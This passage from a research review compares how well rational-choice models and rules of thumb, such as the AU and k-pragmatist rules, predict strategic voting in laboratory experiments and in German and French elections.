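Larger payments might not make people calculate much more accurately. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested this on other tasks with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, raising the stakes by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income. When the stakes were very high, the students took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better, or no better at all. One of the errors they studied was a failure of contingent thinking, the kind of reasoning a voter needs to consider only the cases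 in which one vote would matter.

The result makes it less likely that higher pay would turn people into expected-utility maximizers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the students earned much more for a right answer, while a voter in a large electorate would gain little from a better vote. Even with prizes 100 times as large, deserting a second-placed favourite in the 38:35:30 poll would cost only about a hundredth of a cent among 10,007 voters, so an experiment on stakes would have to use small electorates.

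#### Few votes per person

Some participants in the 2018 data saw a given poll order at most twice, so setting aside one vote could remove all evidence of how a person behaved in that situation. In D36, the AU rule's error was much higher for people who had completed few rounds.

More rounds would help, and so would better use of the existing ones. The random forest benefited greatly from other people's votes. The voting models could too, by starting from parameter values common in the population and adjusting them as a person's own votes come in. This would probably help the two-parameter AU rule more than the k-pragmatist rule, which needs very little data to choose between three values of k.

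### Later tests

Fairstein and colleagues said in 2019 that they were collecting data to test whether the AU rule's advantage grows with more candidates. No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison for plurality polls with four or more candidates. Ghalme and Meir, one of whom also worked on the AU rule, cite the 2019 result as evidence that heuristics fit voters' actions better than rational utility maximization does. Their paper is theoretical.

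In *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on 104 people recruited online. There were five candidates, and people could vote for as many as they liked, as approval voting allows. A person's favourite candidate paid 25 cents if elected, and the others paid 10, 5, 1 and 0 cents. The leader, always a candidate worth a cent or nothing, had four votes so far, and the rest had three each. The researchers varied the number of winners (one, two or three) and the number of ballots still missing (zero, one or three).

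To apply the AU rule, they treated each possible set of approved candidates as a single option and calculated its attainability as in the original rule for referendums. They also tested a version that scores candidates one at a time and approves every candidate above a personal threshold. They fitted both versions to five of each person's ballots and used them to predict the sixth. The table shows how often each model predicted the exact ballot.

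| Model | One winner | Two winners | Three winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU rule for whole ballots | 14% | 16% | 7% |
| Ballot with the highest expected payoff | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| Everyone who pays anything | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| As many favourites as there are winners | 23% | 31% | 58% |
| Candidate-by-candidate AU with a threshold | 58% | 68% | 68% |

The AU rule for whole ballots did worse than expected-payoff maximization in all three conditions. It tended to predict that people would approve nearly every candidate who paid anything, but most people approved only their top few. The candidate-by-candidate version did far better than either, which seems to support the view that people judge candidates separately.

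However, the experiment provides little evidence about how voters use poll standing. The candidates were only one vote apart, and people voted much the same way whichever candidate was ahead and however many ballots were missing. Almost four-fifths of the ballots approved just the voter's top one, two, three or four candidates. A threshold fitted to each person can reproduce that habit without using the poll. A fair comparison would have included a rule that approves each person's usual number of favourites, but Scheuerman and colleagues tested only a version that approves as many candidates as there are winners. With three winners, when most people did approve three candidates, even that version came within ten percentage points of the best model.

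In a laboratory study of instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that the system's complexity reduced strategic voting, but that here too voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb rather than vote sincerely. Some supporters of the system argue that people will vote sincerely because it is too complex for them to vote strategically.

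## Whether the shortcuts hold up in group votes and real elections

In most of the experiments so far, a computer drew the other votes straight from the poll. In a real election, the other voters may also abandon their favourites because of the poll. A voter then has to guess how they will react, which makes an exact calculation harder and a shortcut more tempting. It is also harder for researchers to tell which method a voter used, because each person casts only one vote, and a single vote often fits both.

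### Twelve voters who affect one another

Tyszler and Schram put 288 students at the University of Amsterdam into 24 groups of twelve, and each group held 40 elections between candidates A, B and C. Before every election, the computer randomly gave each student one of three orders of preference: ABC, BCA or CAB. With these orders, a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Students earned 10 points if their favourite won and 1 if their least preferred candidate won. A win for their second choice earned them 3 points in half of the groups and 8 in the rest. Each point was worth five euro cents. In half of the groups at each payoff, students also learned how many of the others had each order of preference.

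Tyszler and Schram predicted the votes with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Each voter works out the expected payoff u of every possible vote, then chooses vote j with probability

P(j) = exp(u(j)/μ) / [exp(u(q1)/μ) + exp(u(q2)/μ) + exp(u(q3)/μ)]

The number μ (mu) measures how error-prone people are. When μ is close to zero, they nearly always choose the best vote, and when it is very large, they choose each candidate a third of the time. Tyszler and Schram estimated μ at 0.55 from a pilot study in São Paulo. If a vote for q1 is worth half a point more than a vote for q2 and 1.5 points more than a vote for q3, a voter with μ = 0.55 chooses q1 about 68% of the time, q2 27% and q3 4%.

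The model is an equilibrium model because each voter's expected payoffs depend on everyone else's mistakes. If the others sometimes vote for their second choices, different ties become likely, which changes what each vote is worth. In equilibrium, people vote for each option with the same probabilities that others expect of them.

The table shows how often students voted for their second choice.

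| Payoff of the second choice | Others' preferences known | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | No | 6% | 5% |
| 3 points | Yes | 16% | 17% |
| 8 points | No | 31% | 19% |
| 8 points | Yes | 31% | 25% |

The model predicted the amount of strategic voting in the low-payoff groups almost exactly, using a μ estimated from different people on another continent. It predicted too much in the high-payoff groups, but it correctly predicted that strategic voting would increase when the second choice was worth more.

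Any rule based on poll standing has trouble explaining the groups without information, because they had no poll. Voters who follow the AU rule vote truthfully if they see all three candidates as equally attainable, yet 19% of votes in the high-payoff groups went to the second choice. In the model from Tyszler and Schram's *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates* (2013), error-free voters would also all vote truthfully here, and the strategic votes come from mistakes and from responses to other people's mistakes. The votes for q3 fit this explanation, because they would have been much more costly mistakes and made up only 1% of the total.

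The effect of the payoff is also evidence against simple cutoff rules such as the k-pragmatist rule, which ignore payoffs. The AU rule and the calculus of voting both take payoffs into account, so the effect is not evidence for one over the other.

#### Where the equilibrium model fails

The model did less well at predicting who would vote strategically. It correctly predicted that people would desert their favourite most often when it had the fewest supporters, and they did so more than half the time. But in the low-payoff groups with information, it wrongly predicted more votes for q2 when q3 had the most supporters than when q2 did. Among people whose favourite was behind, 44% voted for q2 when q2 led and 29% when q3 led.

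When their favourite was in second place, students in five of the six low-payoff groups deserted it for q2 more often if q2 was leading than if q2 was last. This looks like leader bias. The difference could have been due to chance in a simple comparison of the six groups, but it was clear in a regression on the individual votes.

Hardly anyone voted for their least preferred candidate (q3) when that candidate was leading. In the groups with information, q3 got between 1.5% and 2.5% of the votes. About 27% of all votes came from people whose least preferred candidate was leading, so even if they cast every q3 vote, no more than about 9% of them voted this way. In the online elections with simulated voters, the share of such voters who did so was 15% to 19%. A vote in a group of twelve is much more likely to matter, which may be why fewer people there voted this way.

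The model has more trouble with large electorates. If the payoff differences in the example above were ten times smaller, the voter would choose q1, q2 and q3 with probabilities of 37%, 34% and 28%. In an electorate of 999,999, the predicted votes are close to random unless μ is below about 0.1. Tyszler and Schram do not intend the model for electorates that large and suggest ways to adapt it. But Tal and colleagues' participants behaved much the same with 10,007 voters as with 103, which no single value of μ could produce, because the expected loss from a wrong vote was thousands of times smaller in the larger electorate.

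### Why a model can fit the totals and miss the people

Tyszler and Schram judged their model mainly by group averages, whereas Fairstein and colleagues judged theirs by individual votes. These tests measure different things, so both models can do well. In the groups with information, the AU rule had the lowest individual error of the voting models.

In two hypothetical populations of 100 people, each person votes ten times with their favourite in last place. In the first, 60 people habitually compromise and 40 habitually vote truthfully, but everyone breaks their habit one time in ten. In the second, nobody has a habit, and each person has a 58% chance of compromising in each vote.

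| | Two habits | One shared probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises in 1,000 votes | 580 | 580 |
| Correct when predicting a compromise every time | 58% | 58% |
| Correct when predicting each person's usual vote from their other nine | 90% | 53% |
| People who compromise between three and seven times | 7 | 85 |

A model that gives everyone the same 58% probability matches the total in both populations. In the first, it captures almost nothing about individuals, and a rule of thumb fitted to each person predicts far better. In the second, these personal rules predict worse than making the same guess for everyone, because they include chance variation as if it were habit.

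A rule can also fit individuals well but get the total wrong. In the second population, the best fixed prediction is that each person compromises, which is right 58% of the time. But adding up those predictions gives 1,000 compromises instead of 580.

The last row of the table gives a test for telling the populations apart, and Tyszler and Schram's data could support it because each student voted 40 times. They report that strategic voting varied little between individuals, with a standard deviation below three percentage points. That is too small to be the raw spread of individual rates, because even if every student had the same 20% chance of voting strategically, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points over 40 votes. The figure may be an estimate with chance variation removed, but even then it would not show that the students followed the same rule. A student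 who compromises only when their favourite is last could cast as many strategic votes as one who follows the leader whenever it is q2.

A fair comparison would require fitting a quantal response model to each person and testing it on votes not used in the fitting, as Fairstein and colleagues did with their rules.

### When the voting rule changes

When a shortcut and a calculation lead to the same vote, it is hard to tell which one a voter used. Changing the voting rule can make them lead to different votes. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, varied the rule for 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal.

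Most groups had 21 voters and some had about 63. Each voter had a position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates, labelled A to E, stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each voter earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for each unit of distance between their position and the winner's. Every group held four elections in a row under one voting rule, then four under another, with the results announced after each election. There was no poll, so the previous election's result served as one.

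The researchers compared truthful voting with a strategic model and two shortcuts, the k-pragmatist rule with k = 2 and k = 3. In the strategic model, voters maximize their expected payoff and correctly foresee everyone else's vote, apart from a small chance that one person makes a mistake. The table gives the share of votes each model predicted correctly in the first and last elections of a series.

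| Model | One round, first election | One round, fourth election | Two rounds, first election | Two rounds, fourth election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 69% | 45% | 74% | 55% |
| Strategic | 54% | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Best of the top two | 50% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Best of the top three | 68% | 67% | 64% | 76% |

#### One round

Blais and colleagues conclude that rational choice theory predicts votes very well in one-round elections. By the fourth election, its strategic model was right 87% of the time, against 80% for the top-two shortcut. But these percentages cover different sets of votes. The strategic model makes no prediction when the leader is four or more votes ahead, because no vote can then change the result. In the fourth elections, it gave a single testable prediction for 263 votes, while the shortcut did so for 693.

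Blais and colleagues describe the two models as almost identical where both apply. If the models agreed on all 263 of those votes, the shortcut must also have correctly predicted about 76% of the other 430. People kept voting for the better of the two leaders even when, according to the strategic model, it made no difference how they voted. The one-round results therefore support the shortcut at least as well as they support the strategic model.

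#### Two rounds

In a two-round election, the top two candidates go to a run-off unless one wins a majority in the first round. A voter at position 7 earns 19 if B wins, 17 if C wins and 13 if D wins. C, the centrist, would beat anyone in a run-off. A run-off between B and D would be a toss-up, worth 16 on average to this voter. The voter does best by voting for C, because getting C into the run-off secures 17. A voter using the top-three shortcut would instead choose B, their favourite among the strongest candidates.

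Among voters in position 7, and in the matching position 13, who should have deserted their favourite for C, about 80% stayed with their favourite. A voter at position 7 could justify this only by believing that B had more than a two-thirds chance of beating D, which would be strange, since everyone knew that the voters were spread evenly along the line.

These same electorates did abandon candidates who had no chance. In two-round elections, extremists who had to choose between their favourite and the strategic vote stayed with their favourite only 26% of the time. This is good evidence that people consider who is still in the race without working out what each possible run-off would bring. However, it comes from only 43 votes by extremists and 91 by moderates, and most of the moderates' votes were at positions 7 and 13.

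#### Approval voting and ranked ballots

Under approval voting, a strategic voter approves every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, and approves the leader too if they prefer it to the runner-up. This rule correctly predicted 87% of the decisions to approve or not approve a candidate. Blais and colleagues suspect that any simple rule based on who can win would lead to similar votes, so the high score does not show that people calculated. The 87% also counts each candidate separately. If the errors were independent, the rule would predict all five decisions correctly on only about half of the ballots.

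Expected-payoff maximization did much worse on the whole ballots that Scheuerman and colleagues scored, but some of the voters' mistakes cost them little money. For example, a voter might earn 25, 10, 5, 1 or 0 cents depending on the winner, in an election where the 1-cent candidate leads the rest by one vote and no ballots are missing. Approving only the favourite creates a two-way tie worth 13 cents on average, while also approving the second choice creates a three-way tie worth 12. A model that allows for mistakes would predict that many people approve both.

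With three winners, the best ballot in the same position approves two candidates and earns 36 cents. Approving a third leaves four candidates tied for three places and lowers average earnings to about 31 cents. Yet 62% of ballots in the three-winner elections approved three candidates. Matching the number of approvals to the number of winners is a natural habit, but it cost these voters more than approving an extra candidate did when there was only one winner, so a low cost does not explain their choice. Researchers can use this design to distinguish calculation from habit, but it provides little evidence about how people use poll standing.

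Blais and colleagues also tested the single transferable vote, under which people rank the candidates and the weakest drop out one by one. Voters put about 91% of the pairs of candidates in their true order of preference. Blais and colleagues call this sincere voting, but a ballot with five candidates contains ten pairs, so the average ballot had nearly one pair reversed. This is consistent with Dellis and Kröger's finding that people use rules of thumb under this system too. Blais and colleagues did not work out a strategic prediction, so their ranked ballots cannot show whether people calculated.

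### Real parties and real preferences

In political elections, researchers do not set the payoffs, and the early tests relied on surveys. Paul Abramson and colleagues (1992) studied whether voters in the 1988 US presidential primaries considered candidates' chances as well as their own preferences, and André Blais, Robert Young and Miriam Lapp (2000) tested the calculus of voting on Canadian turnout data. In surveys about candidate choice, researchers commonly ask how likely each candidate is to win and use the answers in place of the chance that a vote will be decisive, so they assume the substitution that a test would need to detect.

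#### An experiment inside two campaigns

In *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, Meffert and Gschwend (2011) ran an experiment that combined real parties with invented polls. It took place in January 2006, as election campaigns were starting in the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate. Parties there win seats in proportion to their votes, but a party with less than 5% gets none. The analysis covers 200 students who were eligible to vote in Germany.

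The students ranked five parties, and the software assigned each student to the state governed by the large party they preferred. They then browsed 90 headlines and articles, which changed every 45 seconds, before voting. Some articles reported a poll that the researchers had altered at random.

- In a safe version, the student's preferred small party had 10%.
- In a close version, it had 4% if the student supported that party, or 5% if the student supported the large one.
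- In a third version, all three small parties had about 7%.

The polls changed what students expected, though not by as much as they should have. Students who saw their preferred small party at 10% predicted 9.8% for it on average. Those who saw it at 4% were more hopeful and predicted 6.4%, which would put it safely in parliament. But the lowest result this second group thought likely averaged 4.1%, so they understood that the party might not get in. Students who knew little about politics made much better forecasts if they read more articles about the polls, and could catch up with the best informed.

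Meffert and Gschwend found support for the theory of strategic voting, but only for a small number of voters. Most insincere votes (votes for a party other than the voter's favourite) had other explanations. They warn against the common practice of counting every insincere vote as strategic. Earlier studies typically estimate that 5% to 15% of the electorate votes strategically, and some of these estimates may be too high for that reason.

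Because the polls were random, this is a good test of whether poll standing affects votes. It is a weaker test of how voters use poll standing, because a supporter of a small party at 4% has reason to abandon it under almost any theory, and one final vote isn't enough to tell which rule the person followed.

Supporters of the large party offer a better test. Their favourite is safe at 41% but would need a partner to govern, so they might "lend" a vote to a small coalition partner at 5% to keep it in parliament. That vote is dominated in the poll-based sense, and neither the k-pragmatist rule nor the AU rule ever predicts it. A voter who considers when one vote could change the outcome could easily choose it.

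However, German parties openly ask for such votes, and half of the students saw politicians in the preferred parties endorse the coalition. Meffert and Gschwend would call a vote insincere but not strategic if the voter simply did what a party asked, without calculating anything.

#### Safe, risky and out

In the 2024 European election, 38 lists competed in France under a 5% threshold, and 12% of votes went to lists that fell short. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues asked people how they would rank the lists if a vote for a list below the threshold passed to the voter's next choice (*Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, 2025). They compared each person's top-ranked list with that person's actual or intended vote.

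They sorted the parties into three groups. In theory, a party is safe if it enters parliament regardless of how a given voter votes, out if it fails regardless, and risky if that one vote could decide whether it enters. In practice, they used the final results. Five parties with at least 7% of the vote counted as safe, two with between 5% and 6% as risky, and 31 with less than 3% as out.

One sample was 2,838 volunteers, mostly young, left-wing and highly educated, who answered before the election. The other had 895 usable answers from people a survey company paid to take part after the election. The table covers rankings of any length.

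| Top of the ranking compared with the vote | Volunteers | Paid sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same party | 70.2% | 80.4% |
| Voted for a party with more support | 28.6% | 6.2% |
| – left an out party for a safe one | 21.0% | 3.2% |
| – left an out party for a risky one | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| – left a risky party for a safe one | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Voted for a party with less support | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Voted for a party they did not rank | 0.7% | 10.4% |

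Many volunteers seem to have abandoned a small party because it could not win seats. The evidence from the paid sample is much weaker. Fewer people in that sample moved to a larger party than voted for a party they then left out of their ranking, and half as many moved to a smaller party as to a larger one. Some paid participants seem to have filled in the form as fast as they could.

Delemazure and colleagues assume that the party a person ranked first is their true favourite. The survey answers had no consequences, so people had little reason to hide their preference. But the survey began with a lesson on wasted votes, which may have encouraged some people to rank first a small party they would not otherwise have considered.

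A voter who wanted their vote to tip the balance would be drawn to a risky party, while one who wanted a party certain to win seats would choose a safe one. Among volunteers who left an out party, about seven chose a safe party for every one who chose a risky party. This was about the same as the ratio of votes for safe and risky parties in the election itself, so these voters do not appear to have sought out the parties that their vote could save.

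Voters may still have estimated each party's chances. Under proportional representation, a vote for a safe party still adds to its share of the seats, and a voter may have liked the safe parties better. The French data contain only one vote per person and no measure of how much each voter valued each party, so they can't be used to distinguish someone who estimated chances from someone who ruled out the parties below 5%.

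### The effect of rank alone

French elections to the national parliament and local councils provide a sharper test, though without any information about individuals. Two candidates always qualify for the second round, and a third or fourth can join them with enough votes. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2023), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, compared candidates with almost the same number of first-round votes who finished one place apart. These candidates should be alike on average in everything except rank, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of rank.

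An earlier version of the paper, Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud's *The Large Effects of a Small Win* (2021), covers 22,557 races between 1958 and 2017. The table shows the effects in percentage points. The last column is a lower bound because candidates who stayed in the race may differ from those who dropped out.

| First-round place | Chance of staying in the race | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if the candidate stays |
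|---|---|---|---|
| First instead of second | +5.6 | +5.8 | at least +2.9 |
| Second instead of third | +23.5 | +9.9 | at least +6.9 |
| Third instead of fourth | +14.6 | +2.2 | at least +3.0 |

Much of the effect comes from parties, since allied parties often agree that the lower-placed candidate should withdraw. But voters also moved towards the higher-placed candidate when both candidates stayed in the race.

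Following the first-round order can be rational when there are three or more candidates. If two left-wing candidates are level and a right-wing candidate could beat both, left-wing voters need to agree on one of them, and the first-round order is an obvious way to choose. A voter who expects others to follow the order should follow it too, as in Myerson and Weber's voting equilibria. Consistent with this, the effects were larger when the two candidates shared a political orientation.

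When only two candidates qualify, voters don't need to coordinate and should simply choose the one they prefer. Finishing first still gave candidates a large advantage, which Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues attribute mainly to voters' wish to back a winner. They found no sign that newspapers gave the higher-placed candidate more or kinder coverage. The advantage is the best evidence that something like leader bias exists outside laboratory experiments, where only a few cents are at stake.

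The result is also evidence about the kind of proxy people use. Under the AU rule, two candidates with equal shares have the same attainability, so rank should have no effect. Rank should matter under the k-pragmatist rule, because a voter with k = 2 drops whoever came third, however narrowly. The effect of rank on voters was largest between second and third place. If voters knew that the candidates were practically level, this favours a rule based on ranks over one based on shares.

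Many voters may not have known how large the lead was. Someone who heard only that one candidate "came first" might have imagined a comfortable lead and judged the candidates accordingly. The election results cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record what voters had read or believed.

The pattern also holds outside France. In 4,075 races from 19 other countries, finishing first instead of second raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and finishing second instead of third raised it by 15.8.

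Some French voters don't follow the order of the candidates. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) compares second rounds where a third candidate narrowly qualified with second rounds where one narrowly missed qualifying. The third candidate attracted some people who would otherwise have stayed at home and others who would have voted for one of the top two. Those who switched from the top two did so even when the third candidate was very unlikely to win, and so gave up their say in which of the top two won.
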